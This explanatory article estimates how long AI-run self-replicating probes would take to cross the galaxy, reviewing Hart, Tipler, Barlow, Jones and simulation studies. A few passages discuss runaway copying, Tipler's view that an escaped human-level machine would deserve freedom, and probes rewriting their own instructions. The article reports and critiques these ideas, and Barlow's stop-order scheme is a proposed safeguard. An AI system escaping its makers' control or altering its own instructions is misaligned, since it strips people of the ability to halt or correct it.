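# How long AI would need to spread across the galaxy or the universe

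## What has to be timed: preparation, travel and pauses

An AI that could run mines, factories and spacecraft might send machines to other stars, where they would build copies of themselves and send those on. Since the 1970s astronomers, physicists and engineers have estimated how long such machines would take to spread, and their answers run from 300 years to many billions of years. The answers differ partly because the researchers disagree about engines and factories, but mostly because they measure different things. One estimate covers the time machines would need to cross the Milky Way, while another covers the time to reach galaxies billions of light-years away. (A light-year is the distance light travels in a year.) The 300-year figure, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave for the whole universe in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, also depends on finding a way around the speed of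 light, which Kurzweil calls a conjecture.

Suppose the clock starts with human-level AI, meaning an AI that can do the mental work of a skilled person, including design and engineering. Preparation time runs from that point to the first launch of self-copying machines. It covers whatever people and AI must still invent and build, such as engines, power supplies and a factory small enough to ship. The machines then travel as probes, which in this literature are uncrewed spacecraft bound for another star or galaxy. Authors give a probe's speed as a fraction of c, the speed of light, so 0.1c is a tenth of the speed of light. A pause is the time a probe spends at a star before its copies leave.

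Travel and pauses together determine the front speed, the speed at which the edge of the settled region moves outward. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, divides the length of one hop by the time that a hop and a pause take together:

front speed = h / (T + h/v)

Here h is the hop in light-years, T the pause in years and v the speed of the probe as a fraction of c. Barlow assumes hops of 100 light-years, a pause of 1,000 years and probes at 0.01c. Each flight then lasts 10,000 years, the pause adds a tenth to that, and the front moves at ten-elevenths of the probe's speed. Pauses therefore hardly matter for slow probes, but they matter a lot for fast ones. With the same hop and pause, raising the probe's speed from 0.1c to 0.99c only raises the front's speed from 0.05c to 0.09c, because the faster probe flies for about 100 years and then spends 1,000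 years building.

Where to stop timing is a separate choice. The earliest end point is the first launch, which ends the preparation time. Much later, the front reaches the far side of the galaxy, and the time it takes to get there from the near side is the crossing time. The fill-in time, after which machines have reached nearly every star, is longer because the front can leave unvisited stars behind. In the simulations in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (Nicholson and Forgan, 2013), the last few stars took a disproportionate share of the time, though Nicholson and Forgan attribute this to the crude rule by which their probes chose targets. The most remote end point is the last galaxy in the reachable universe, the region that something leaving now at or below light speed could ever get to. Because space is expanding, even light needs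 many billions of years to get near the edge of that region.

The table gives flight times alone, with no pauses and no allowance for speeding up or slowing down.

| Journey | Distance in light-years | At 0.01c | At 0.1c | At 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star | 4.2 | 420 years | 42 years | 4.2 years |
| Width of the galaxy | about 100,000 | 10 million years | 1 million years | 101,000 years |
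| Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy | about 2.5 million | 250 million years | 25 million years | 2.5 million years |

These are years on Earth. At 0.99c, a clock aboard the probe would run about seven times slower, so the machinery would wear less, but the results would reach home no sooner. All three speeds are far beyond those of present spacecraft. At 30 kilometres a second, about a ten-thousandth of light speed, University of Maryland's *Colonization of the Milky Way* gives a billion years for crossing the galaxy, which is more than ten billion years old. The trip to Andromeda at that speed would take longer than the universe has existed, so spreading between galaxies, unlike spreading within one, depends on much better engines.

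### The self-replicating probe

A single spacecraft visiting stars one after another would never finish. The galaxy has a few hundred billion stars, and the University of Maryland notes put the route past all of them at around a trillion light-years, farther than light could travel in the age of the universe. If each probe instead makes one copy of itself at every stop, the fleet doubles each time, and 37 doublings turn one probe into more than a hundred billion. After that, how long the spread takes depends on distance and hence the front speed, not on the number of probes.

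The physicist Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, stresses that the builders of a self-copying probe pay for only one, since its descendants use asteroids and other local material. For a small survey, the extra complexity of copying may not be worthwhile. *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration* (1980) found that copying is the better strategy for searches of more than 1,000 stars reaching beyond 100 light-years.

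The theory comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who lectured on it at the University of Illinois in 1949. The lectures appeared after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Von Neumann began by reasoning that a machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes, because it must hold a full description of the product as well as the means of producing it. Each generation of machines should therefore be simpler than its parent, yet living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves.

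His answer needs three machines and a coded description. The constructor reads the description of any object and builds that object from nearby parts. The copier duplicates descriptions. The controller makes the other two act in order. First the copier makes two copies of the description. Then the constructor uses up one copy in building the object, and the controller attaches the other to the finished object and releases the object. If the object is itself a constructor, copier and controller, the result is a second set of all three, with its own description, ready to repeat the process. The copier duplicates the description instead of the machine because a line of symbols is easy to copy piece by piece. A machine's parts connect in every direction, which makes it hard to keep track of which ones the copier has already copied.

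Von Neumann also inferred that a machine needs a minimum number of parts to make machines as complex as itself or more complex. With fewer parts, it can make only simpler machines. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions for machines built from a dozen or two kinds of very simple parts.

Von Neumann's imaginary machine floated among an endless supply of finished parts, and he left fuel and energy for later. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, he did not apply the idea to space. A self-reproducing space probe, often called a von Neumann probe, has to start with ore and gas. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) was the first serious attempt to work out what that would involve. Freitas took Daedalus, a fusion-powered starship that members of the British Interplanetary Society had designed on paper, and enlarged it so that it could slow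 down at its target. The enlarged ship weighs about 10 million tonnes, nearly all of it fuel, and carries a payload of 1,000 tonnes. It cruises at 12 percent of c and reaches Barnard's Star, six light-years away, in about 51 years. There a 443-tonne "seed" lands on a moon of a giant planet and builds a factory, which produces one new ship every 500 years with fuel from the planet's atmosphere.

Freitas estimates that a full generation would take roughly a thousand years. At six light-years per generation, the front would advance at about 0.6 percent of the speed of light, a twentieth of the ship's cruising speed. Construction takes up almost all the time in this design, so faster construction would speed up the front far more than a faster ship would.

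Barlow warns that, with anything like present technology, such a probe would be a collection of different machines rather than something like a large bacterium. Robots would survey and mine, and a slow assembler would refine what they gather and then build a big factory.

Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that copying errors could turn self-replicating probes into a kind of cancer that consumes the galaxy, and that a prudent civilization would therefore never build them. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, replies that filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion copyings, while a human body goes through some 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, often without a single malignancy. Nicholson and Forgan object that one probe would contain a great many parts comparable to cells, which seems right. Wiley's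 better argument, taken from Tipler, is that engineers can make a machine check each copy of its instructions and block a faulty one from starting. Even so, Barlow's scheme needs about 1,000 generations to cover the galaxy, and no one has experience keeping a machine design intact for nearly that many.

### Why machines travel better than people

In early versions of the argument, people or beings like them settled the galaxy. Ornstein (1982) observed in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* that Tipler replaced them with machines because colonists are fragile and costly to keep alive. The table shows how long colonists would have to survive in transit. A flight to the nearest star takes 42 years, which is most of a working life, and a 100-light-year hop at 0.1c takes a thousand years. People would need air, food and a functioning society throughout, while machines would need spare parts and protection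 from radiation.

Living settlers and machines also differ after they arrive. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) distinguishes a living species that gradually settles inviting worlds from machines that spread whether or not a world is inviting. Living settlers may skip a star that has no pleasant planet, which leaves holes in the settled region. Kipping expects this to matter less for machines that need only raw material. Wiley adds that a civilization made up of computers would explore and settle at the same time. The newcomers populate a system while the next ships are under construction, so no slower wave of colonists has to follow.

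An AI can also travel as a signal. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, describe one that moves at light speed, by radio or laser, between probes at different stars. This works only where a receiver and a computer are already in place. Hardware must first travel to each star slower than light, so signalling does little to speed up the expansion front, although it would let improvements made at home reach old probes.

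### What more intelligence changes

Exchanging messages with a probe at the nearest star would take more than eight years, so the probe has to make its own decisions. Researchers disagree about how intelligent it must be. Barlow thinks the decisions are hard but narrow, such as what an asteroid consists of and whether robots can move it to the factory, and do not require human-level initiative and judgement. He even sees reasons to keep the probes less intelligent than people. Hein and Baxter think the AI must be more capable, because its main problem is adapting the probe's design to whatever a star system contains. Mining an icy comet, for example, requires different processes from mining a rocky moon. A machine that only follows its training would do badly in surroundings unlike those it trained on.

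Barlow's lower requirement for AI suits his scheme, in which Earth stays in charge and instructions pass from colony to colony. Instructions grow more out of date with distance, by at least tens of thousands of years at the far side of the galaxy, so colonies there would probably have to make their own judgements. The dispute matters much less for timing once human-level AI exists, since such an AI can by definition do the design work that Hein and Baxter require. In 2018 they estimated that a spacecraft with the computing power of a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tons by 2050–2060, less than Freitas's payload.

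The journey therefore doesn't require superintelligence, an AI far better than the best people at almost all mental work. But superintelligence might shorten the preparation, the pauses and the flights through better and faster engineering. How much it would shorten the preparation is very uncertain, because mines and factories take time to build however good the plans are. Flight times have a firm lower limit because nothing can travel faster than light.

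Under relativity, the energy a probe needs rises without bound as its speed approaches c. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) gives 12.5 gigawatt-hours for a 10-kilogram probe at 0.01c, roughly what a square kilometre of solar collectors in space produces in a few hours. The same probe needs about 100 times as much at 0.1c and about 120,000 times as much at 0.99c, not counting engine losses or the energy needed to stop. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) points out that nothing is faster than light, and on known physics that holds for a superintelligence too. A 0.1c probe can therefore be made at most ten times faster, and no front can cross the galaxy in less than about 100,000 years. Wormholes would be a way around the limit if they existed and a machine could pass through them, but nobody has found one.

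### Why people made the estimates

Most of the people who worked out these times were arguing about aliens rather than trying to forecast AI. At lunch in Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. According to *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Gray, 2016), he was doubting that travel between stars is feasible. Michael Hart made the stronger argument in 1975 that other civilizations do not exist, because they would have colonized the galaxy by now and they are not here. In 1980 Tipler estimated that self-replicating machines of roughly human intelligence could colonize the galaxy in under 300 million years.

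A rough figure is enough for that purpose, because an older civilization has had time to fill the galaxy whether it takes 3 million years or 300 million. Nobody therefore had much reason to estimate the preparation time precisely. Barlow allows "a few hundred years" for the technology. Wiley allows 200 to 500 years from a civilization's technological rise, which he dates on Earth to about a century before he wrote. Neither guess is based on a model of industry. Kipping works on a scale of billions of years and treats the takeover of an entire galaxy as instantaneous.

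## Calculations on paper of the time to cross the galaxy

The simplest estimates need only a distance, a speed, a hop length and a pause. Probes that cross a distance D in hops of length h make D/h hops. Each hop takes h/v years of flight at speed v and then T years of building. Multiplying the number of hops by the time for each gives

crossing time = D/v + (D/h) × T

This is Barlow's formula for the front speed, rearranged to separate flying time from building time. The total flying time, D/v, does not depend on hop length. The total building time is (D/h) × T, so longer hops save time only by reducing the number of stops.

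Barlow's probes travel at 0.01c in 100-light-year hops and pause for 1,000 years at each stop. Crossing 100,000 light-years takes 10 million years of flying, and 1,000 stops add 1 million years of building. The total is 11 million years, which Barlow rounds to 10 million. Doubling the speed to 0.02c would cut the total to 6 million years.

Suppose instead that probes travel at 0.1c in 10-light-year hops and pause for 500 years at each stop, the time Freitas allowed his factory to build each new ship. Flying takes 1 million years and 10,000 stops take 5 million, so the total is again 6 million. Doubling the probes' speed would save only half a million years, while halving the pause would save 2.5 million. Stretching the hops to 100 light-years would save 4.5 million years without any improvement to the engine or the factory. But each probe would then have to survive a flight of 1,000 years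 instead of 100. Barlow defines the longest hop as the greatest distance at which a probe has a better than 90 percent chance of arriving.

Early progress would look slow from Earth. Barlow's first probes would go to 10 to 100 of the nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and arrive 400 to 2,000 years after launch. After 4,500 years, people would have detailed data on every star within about 30 light-years, a tiny part of the galaxy.

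### Hart and Tipler

The best-known short estimate, from Hart's *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975), is for people. Hart supposed that humans send expeditions to the 100 nearest stars at 0.1c and that the colonies then send out their own. With no pause between trips, settlers would cross most of the galaxy within 650,000 years. At that speed they would travel 65,000 light-years, which is less than the galaxy's full width, presumably because the expansion starts from Earth and not from one edge. If each pause lasts about as long as a voyage, the time roughly doubles. Hart allowed 2 million years in all and compared that with the age of the galaxy, which is about 5,000 times longer.

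His ships burn hydrogen by nuclear fusion and set out with about nine times their own weight in fuel, assuming a third of the fusion energy goes into motion. The crew might live and die on board over several generations, or travel in suspended animation. Hart's nearest targets lie within 20 light-years, so a voyage to one lasts at most 200 years, and so does a pause of the same length. The pause is the weak point of the calculation, because in that time the passengers of one ship would have to become a society that builds starships.

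Tipler's 1980 paper replaced the settlers with machines. Its Catalan translation, *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (Tipler 1981), gives two crossing times. The shorter assumes that probes travel at 0.05c, stars are 5 light-years apart, and a machine takes 100 years to copy itself and its rocket. Each hop then takes 100 years of flight and 100 of building, so the front moves at 0.025c and crosses the galaxy in 4 million years.

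The longer time, 300 million years, assumes rockets no better than those of 1980. A chemical rocket could swing past Jupiter, drop towards the Sun and fire its engine at the closest point. It would then leave the solar system at about 90 kilometres a second, or 0.0003c. At that speed, a flight of 5 light-years would take nearly 17,000 years, and a 1,000-year pause between flights would add only 6 percent to the time.

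The figures of 4 million and 300 million years are results for two different probes, though writers usually quote them as a range, as if they showed the uncertainty in a single estimate. Tipler described how a civilization could launch a cheap, slow probe carrying the plans for a 0.1c ship, and the probe could build fast ships at its first star. The slow flight would then happen only once and add something over 10,000 years to a total of several million. So the 300 million years holds only if the machines never improve on a 1980 rocket, which is hard to believe because Tipler assumes they have human-level intelligence. He used the figure because his argument about aliens worked even if crossing the galaxy took that long.

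Later papers also misattribute figures. Wiley credits 4 million to 300 million years jointly to Hart, Tipler and the Los Alamos physicist Eric Jones, although Hart's time is well below that range.

Gurzadyan, in *Kolmogorov Complexity, String Information, Panspermia and the Fermi Paradox*, assumes that self-copying probes travel at 0.001c and make 10,000 hops of one parsec (3.26 light-years). At about 3,000 years a hop, the journey takes 30 million years. But the calculation leaves out any pauses between hops, and 10,000 parsecs is only a third of the galaxy's width. Flying the whole width at that speed would take 100 million years.

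Centauri Dreams reports a calculation by Matloff that considers only doubling. The number of occupied star systems doubles every 500,000 years, so it reaches 68.7 billion after 36 doublings, or 18 million years. But to reach that many stars, the probes would have to spread over about 20,000 light-years, which in 18 million years takes an average speed of more than 300 kilometres a second. Matloff's slowest probes rely on unpowered gravity assists from giant planets, which are far too weak to give that speed. The doubling would soon slow down, because most new probes would be far behind the front and find the stars around them already occupied.

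### Settlers who move when they are crowded

William Newman and Carl Sagan (1978) thought that Hart had confused the speed of a ship with the speed of a colonization front. In *Galactic Civilizations*, a report that became a journal article in 1981, they point out that colonies of colonies do most exploring, after long waits. The Phoenicians settled Carthage, the Carthaginians settled ports in Iberia, the Iberians reached America, and the United States now explores the solar system. Each colony needed centuries or millennia to gather the resources for its own ventures.

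To put numbers on the wait, they used a type of equation that ecologists had applied to muskrats spreading through central Europe. The population of each world grows until the world can support no more. People emigrate more readily as crowding increases, and they move towards emptier worlds. The front then advances at roughly

front speed ≈ 0.4 × d × √(g × e)

where d is the distance between habitable systems, g is the yearly growth rate of the population and e is the fraction of the population that emigrates each year. Newman and Sagan set d at about 10 light-years and g at one in 10,000. For e they chose one in 100 million, which is about what Earth would manage by launching one ship of 10,000 people every century.

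The resulting front moves at about a kilometre a second, slower than the Voyager spacecraft. Newman and Sagan put the nearest advanced civilization some 200 light-years away, and its settlers would take 30 million years to reach Earth, or 13 billion years if they allowed no population growth. At a kilometre or so a second, crossing the galaxy's 100,000 light-years would take about 25 billion years, longer than the universe has existed. Faster ships would hardly help, because the settlers spend nearly all the time waiting for their worlds to fill. Newman and Sagan remark that even faster-than-light travel would make little difference.

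Jones also had people emigrate from full settlements, and got a far faster front. In a chapter of Zuckerman and Hart's *Extraterrestrials* (1995), he scattered settlement sites about 7 light-years apart in a computer model, with ships at 0.1c and no voyage longer than about 72 light-years. The results fit the formula

front speed ≈ 0.7 × g × d / ln(2g/e)

Jones assumed a growth rate of one in 1,000 a year because he considered the much higher rates since the industrial revolution temporary. For emigration he assumed one in 10,000 a year, a third of the rate from Europe to North America in the eighteenth century. At these rates, the front moves at 0.17 percent of the speed of light and crosses the galaxy in 60 million years.

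The logarithm, ln, appears because a colony starts small and multiplies. When fewer people emigrate, the new settlement needs more doublings before it is full, and each doubling takes the same time. At Jones's preferred rates, a settlement takes about 3,000 years to fill, while a typical flight takes a little over 70. Cutting emigration ten-thousandfold, to the rate that Newman and Sagan used, lengthens the filling time only to about 12,000 years. Jones therefore put the crossing time at no more than 300 million years even at that lower rate.

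Jones's formula gives a front about 18 times as fast as Newman and Sagan's with their rates and spacing, but only about twice as fast with the rates and spacing Jones prefers. Optimism about people therefore explains much, but not all, of the gap between the two results. Jones argues that Newman and Sagan's equation does not apply to stars. It comes from the physics of one gas mixing into another, and it works when density changes little over the distance a molecule travels between collisions. In interstellar settlement, a full system can sit next to an empty one. With Newman and Sagan's rates, the sloping edge of the settled region would be about a hundredth as wide as the gap between neighbouring systems, which makes no sense when people can live only in the systems. I find no obvious answer to this objection in the equation itself.

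 The case for long waits between voyages does not depend on it, however, and Jones's own settlers wait for thousands of years.

Population pressure reasonably explains why people move, but it fits purposeful machines badly. A probe does not need to wait until its star system is full. It builds the number of copies in its instructions and launches them, so the pause lasts as long as construction takes. Wiley also distinguishes deliberate exploration from the diffusion of a population, and Newman and Sagan accept that a slow front does not rule out special missions to interesting targets. At a growth rate of one in 1,000 a year, a population doubles in about 700 years, but a machine industry need not grow at that rate.

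Tipler also drew on the ecology of islands, where new arrivals reproduce as fast as they can and begin conserving their surroundings only after they have been settled for some time. Since the front consists of new arrivals, restraint behind it would not slow it down. Crowding might still determine when machines spread if they sought only raw material and not exploration, because they could stay at home until material ran short there.

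### Runaway copying

The runaway copying that Sagan and Newman warned of in 1983 would take at least as long to consume the galaxy as the front takes to cross it, because machines cannot consume stars they have not reached. In the faster cases above, that is several million years. The doublings alone would take much less time. A 10-million-tonne ship like Freitas's needs only about 100 doublings to match the mass of the galaxy's stars, or 50,000 years at one doubling every 500 years. The risk of a runaway is a reason not to launch such machines, but it would not slow the crossing if someone launched them anyway.

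Tipler had already offered two answers besides blocking faulty copies. One was that the probes could found colonies of their builders' species, which could destroy any machine that escaped control. The other was that an escaped machine of human intelligence would be a person with a right to freedom, so its makers need not worry. This second answer would not reassure anyone who fears a machine takeover, because it accepts the loss of control.

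Barlow would limit both the number of probes a factory can make and the number of generations. The limit on generations does little by itself, because his scheme needs about 1,000 generations, and at ten copies per generation the probes would outnumber the galaxy's stars after only twelve. A more useful safeguard is for each factory to send out about ten full probes and survey the remaining stars with simpler craft that cannot copy themselves. Barlow estimates that this would cut the number of full copies by a factor of about 1,000.

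He also wants the nearest colonies to ask Earth every century whether to continue. After 1,000 years without a yes, they would send out an order to stop building probes. The order would travel at the speed of light and overtake the front, which moves at 0.009c. Under this rule, the 11-million-year crossing happens only if somebody on Earth keeps agreeing to it throughout, whereas Tipler's probes carry on even after their builders have died out.

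Copying errors might also slow the spread. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that some mutated probes would prey on the others. Wiley replies that the predators would also have to stop to copy themselves, and would start behind a front expanding in every direction. They might destroy the probes behind the front, but would struggle to catch the front itself before it had crossed the galaxy. Wiley also expects a highly intelligent probe to recognise a dangerously abnormal copy. That is reasonable for accidental errors, but a machine able to inspect its instructions may also be able to change them on purpose.

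### What drives the answers, and what they assume

The table puts the main estimates on the same distance, 100,000 light-years, so some times differ from the published ones.

| Estimate | Speed of ships | What sets the pause | Front speed | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hart, no pauses | 0.1c | nothing | 0.1c | 1 million years |
| Hart, pauses as long as voyages | 0.1c | settling in | 0.05c | 2 million years |
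| Tipler, fast probes | 0.05c | 100 years of building | 0.025c | 4 million years |
| Worked case with 10-light-year hops | 0.1c | 500 years of building | 0.017c | 6 million years |
| Barlow | 0.01c | 1,000 years of building | 0.009c | 11 million years |
| Jones, preferred rates | 0.1c | population growth | 0.0017c | 60 million years |
| Tipler, 1980 rockets | 0.0003c | building, a small share | 0.0003c | about 300 million years |
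| Newman and Sagan | makes little difference | population growth | 0.000004c | about 25 billion years |

For machines, even large mistakes about engines and factories don't change the order of magnitude of the crossing time. Probes that travel at 0.01c, hop only 10 light-years at a time and build for 1,000 years at every stop would cross the galaxy in 20 million years. At the same speed and hop length, each stop would have to last around 100,000 years for the crossing to take more than a billion years. The summary of Jones's *Estimates of expansion time scales* reports a similar result for people, whose expansion slows or halts only under extreme assumptions about population growth, emigration or the range of ships.

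All of these results assume that the machines work. If each factory sends out n probes, and each probe has a probability p of arriving and building another factory, the expansion continues only if n × p is greater than one. With Barlow's ten full probes per factory, p has to be above one in ten. Below that level the expansion eventually dies out, however fast the ships are, so there is no crossing time to calculate. Nobody has measured p, because no self-copying probe has ever flown.

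The value of p has to stay high for hundreds or thousands of generations, while copying errors build up and each factory works with whatever its star system contains. The machines or their makers also have to want to continue for millions of years, which the formula does not account for. It further assumes that the stars are fixed and evenly spaced, and that a suitable target is always one hop away.

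## Computer simulations of probes spreading among moving stars

Real stars lie at uneven distances and drift past one another, so a probe may find several targets within reach at one star and none at the next. A simulation can include each star's position and motion, how each probe chooses its next target, how far probes can fly and whether settlements die out. The researchers below could not simulate 100 billion stars, so most simulated far fewer and scaled up, and scaling up introduced errors into some of the results.

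### Fleets that do not copy themselves

In *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* (2007), Bjørk calculated how long a fleet of fixed size would need to search the galaxy for life. Each large probe carries four or eight small ones to a group of 40,000 stars. The small probes fly past the stars at 0.1c, each time heading for the nearest unvisited one, and then return to the large probe, which moves on to the next group. With eight small probes, searching one group takes about 240,000 to 550,000 years, depending on how closely the stars are packed.

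At that rate, eight large probes need 292 million years to cover about 4 percent of the ring around the galaxy's centre where Bjørk thought planets could support life. With 200 large probes, it takes 15 million years. The ring holds about 12 billion suitable stars, so the probes cover a far smaller share of all the galaxy's stars.

A probe that always flies to the nearest new star leaves isolated stars behind and has to come back for them. In *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes*, Cotta and Morales (2009) tried to shorten the routes. Their program repeatedly replaced two legs of a route with two new ones whenever that made the route shorter, and it reassigned stars from the slowest probe to the others. Together, these changes reduced the exploration time by little more than 10 percent.

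The size of the fleet matters far more. Cotta and Morales simulated 50 million years of searching and, assuming the rate stayed the same, estimated how long the probes would take to cover a quarter of the ring. Four large probes with four small ones each would take 11.8 billion years. Eight with eight each would take 3.1 billion, and 64 with 64 each would take 68 million. Nicholson and Forgan misquote the first two figures as about 12 million and 3 million years, a thousand times too short.

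Simple division gives nearly the same answer as the simulation. In the largest of these fleets, 4,096 small probes share about 2.9 billion stars, or about 715,000 each. To finish in 68 million years, each probe must visit one star every 95 years on average. At 0.1c it travels 9.5 light-years in that time, a little more than the typical gap between stars near the Sun. A fleet of fixed size visits stars at a steady rate, whereas a self-copying fleet keeps growing.

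Cotta and Morales suggest that a cautious civilization might still prefer a fixed fleet, which carries no risk of runaway copying. They estimate that 256 large probes, each with 256 small ones, would take 40 to 60 million years, which is within the range of estimates for self-copying probes. But the civilization would have to build more than 65,000 small probes in its home system, and every one would have to work for tens of millions of years. Bjørk thinks machines that durable would be as difficult to build as self-copying ones. According to Nicholson and Forgan, a 2013 model by Cartin showed that component failures can hinder even a survey of the Sun's neighbourhood, and that a larger initial fleet does not completely solve the problem.

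A flyby also leaves nothing behind. An AI that wanted the material or energy of other stars would need machines that stop and build, so these results apply more to exploring the galaxy than to taking it over.

### Self-copying probes and gravity slingshots

Nicholson and Forgan extended *The Effect of Probe Dynamics on Galactic Exploration Timescales* (2012), which had followed a single probe, by simulating probes that copy themselves in boxes of up to 200,000 stars. Whenever a probe reaches a star, it releases one copy, and the two fly to different unvisited stars. Their engines can push them to only 0.00003c, about 9 kilometres a second, which is roughly the speed of the Voyager spacecraft.

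Some of the probes pick up extra speed by slingshot. A probe swings around a star and leaves in a new direction. Measured from the star, its speed is the same before and after. But the star itself is moving through the galaxy, so measured from the galaxy's centre the probe's velocity changes by

Δv = 2 × u × sin(δ/2)

where u is the probe's speed relative to the star and δ is the angle through which the star's gravity turns it. A fast probe passes too quickly to turn much, so the gains shrink as it speeds up. For stars like the Sun, Nicholson and Forgan put the limit at about 0.01c.

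A single probe without slingshots takes around 10 billion years to explore a box of 200,000 stars, while a fleet of self-copying probes takes between 5 and 10 million. With slingshots, the single probe takes 100 million years and the fleet 1 million, so slingshots make the single probe 100 times faster but the fleet only five to ten times faster. Nicholson and Forgan also tried sending each probe to whichever star would give it the biggest boost, but the detours made this slower than using the nearest star.

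Reaching the last 1 percent of stars adds about 40 percent to the total time without slingshots and nearly triples it with them, because the probes choose targets first come, first served. When a probe arrives at its target, it claims the next free star, even if another probe still in flight will soon be much closer to that star. The simulated probes also learn of every claim instantly, which would require signals faster than light. With signals limited to the speed of light, some probes would fly to stars that others had already claimed.

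Copying takes no time in this simulation because the probes gather material from the gas between the stars as they fly. That gas is extremely thin and almost entirely hydrogen and helium, so it is a poor source of metal for a spacecraft. A probe that mined an asteroid instead would have to brake first, losing the speed it had gained. The slingshot results therefore apply better to probes that only explore than to probes that build copies of themselves.

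From the way the times grow with the number of stars, Nicholson and Forgan estimate that probes would take about 100 million years to spread across the whole galaxy without slingshots and 10 million with them. But at 0.00003c a probe covers only 3,000 light-years in 100 million years, about 3 percent of the galaxy's width. The estimate is too low because their box has one star per cubic parsec, about 12 times the density near the Sun. At that density, 100 billion stars would fit into a cube 15,000 light-years wide. Crossing the real galaxy at 0.00003c would take 3.3 billion years, and crossing it in 10 million years with slingshots would require probes to average their top speed of 0.01c. Even 3.3 billion years is well within the galaxy's age, so their conclusion that slow self-copying probes could have filled it still holds.

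### A front carried by moving stars

Near the Sun, stars drift past one another at about 30 kilometres a second, three times as fast as those unassisted probes. Nicholson and Forgan kept the stars in place, but *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2020) lets them move. In its model, a settled system launches a probe when it has built one and an empty, usable system is within range, and the new settlement then does the same. Because the stars move, a settlement whose first neighbours were all out of range can later come within range of new ones.

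Whether the probes or the stars set the pace depends on how many usable systems lie within range. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues measure this with

η = f × ρ × d³

where f is the fraction of systems that the probes can use, ρ is the number of systems per cubic light-year (0.0023 near the Sun) and d is the probe's range in light-years. Above about 0.88, short hops connect nearly all usable systems, and probes set the pace. Below about 0.32, most settlements have to wait for a star to drift into range, and moving stars carry the front. If every star is usable, a range of a little over 7 light-years is enough to reach the higher value. If only 3 percent are usable, it takes a range of about 23 light-years.

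Uneven spacing between stars slows the spread of probes. Suppose probes have a range of 10 light-years, fly at 0.01c and take 100 years to build, and every star is usable. If the stars were exactly 10 light-years apart, the front would cross the galaxy in 11 million years. The formula that Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues derived for scattered, moving stars gives about 28 million years, because hops are often shorter than the full range and some settlements at the front have no empty star ahead and must wait. The formula matched most of the results well when the team checked it against simulations of 10,000 systems at a time, with probes travelling at 0.001c to 0.1c.

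In the slowest case, probes contribute little, and the front moves with the fastest stars, at about 100 kilometres a second. It then crosses 100,000 light-years in 300 million years, however slow the probes are or however few systems they can use. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues plotted no crossing time longer than that, whether a settlement needs 100 or 1,000 years to launch again. They call it an order-of-magnitude estimate. One weakness is that the simulated stars move in straight lines, while real stars orbit the galaxy, and a fast one mostly swings in and out instead of heading for the far side.

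They also asked how long it would take to settle the stars behind the front. Going from one settled system to 100 billion takes about 36 doublings, which fit into 10 billion years if each takes no more than 270 million years. If every star is usable, waiting for stars to pass within range could make a doubling take longer than that only if a probe's range were under 0.07 light-years, a sixtieth of the distance from the Sun to the nearest star. If only 1 percent of stars are usable, the limit rises to 0.7 light-years, which is still very short.

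As in Matloff's calculation, the number of doublings gives only a minimum. The actual fill-in time depends on how quickly probes settle a neighbourhood once the front arrives. With a range of 10 light-years and one star in ten usable, the team's formulas imply that a neighbourhood goes from 1 percent settled to 99 percent in roughly 1.5 million years. The front takes 300 million years to cross the galaxy in that case, so filling in adds almost nothing to the total.

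### Slow ships in a whole galaxy

The same four astronomers, with Jason Wright as lead author, later simulated a whole galaxy like the Milky Way. *The Dynamics of the Transition from Kardashev Type II to Type III* (Wright et al., 2021) presents the result as a video. (On the Kardashev scale, a Type II civilization uses the energy of its star, and a Type III civilization uses that of its galaxy.) The team chose very conservative settings, which Centauri Dreams lists. Ships travel at 10 kilometres a second and go no farther than about 10 light-years, which takes 300,000 years. Each settlement launches at most one ship every 100,000 years and dies out after 100 million years.

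In the simulation, settlements fill the inner galaxy after a billion years. Carpineti (2021), in *Moderately Advanced Aliens Could Easily Take Over A Milky Way-Like Galaxy*, quotes Wright's explanation that the stars' motions cause most of the spread. They smear out what would otherwise be a bubble of settled stars, "like jam getting mixed into oatmeal". Growth is slow at first because the team set the ships' range close to the average distance between stars around the first settlement. The front speeds up when it reaches the crowded centre but stalls in the sparse outer regions, which ships never settle. At one point, a settled star from the halo, the thin cloud of stars around the main disc, passes through the disc and starts a second front far from the first.

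So the limit of 300 million years does not apply to this more realistic galaxy, at least with ships this slow. The stalled outer front also shows that crossing the galaxy does not guarantee filling it in. It is unknown how long these ships would take to fill the whole galaxy, and they may never do so.

The centre could also hold back an expansion by attracting civilizations that would otherwise spread out. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) suggests that some might gather there for the energy of its dense stars and giant black hole. This is a guess about motives, and it would apply to machines only if they wanted energy more than territory.

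### Settlements that stop or die out

In these models, every settlement tries to expand for as long as it lasts. Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, dropped that assumption. He supposed that direct settlement has a maximum distance and that each colony soon develops its own culture, because messages from home take years to arrive. A colony either founds others, with probability P, or never sends anyone.

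Physicists use the same mathematics, called percolation, for water seeping through porous rock. If P is below a critical value, every expansion ends after a limited number of colonies. If P is above it, an expansion can continue indefinitely, although it leaves small empty pockets behind walls of colonies that have stopped expanding. Close to the critical value, both the settled and the empty regions can be enormous.

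On a cubic grid, where each site has six neighbours, the critical value is about 0.31. It would be 0.2 if colonies never shared neighbours, because each colony has five neighbours besides its parent and needs an average of one of them to continue the spread. Colonies do share neighbours, so they sometimes target sites that others have already reached, and this raises the threshold.

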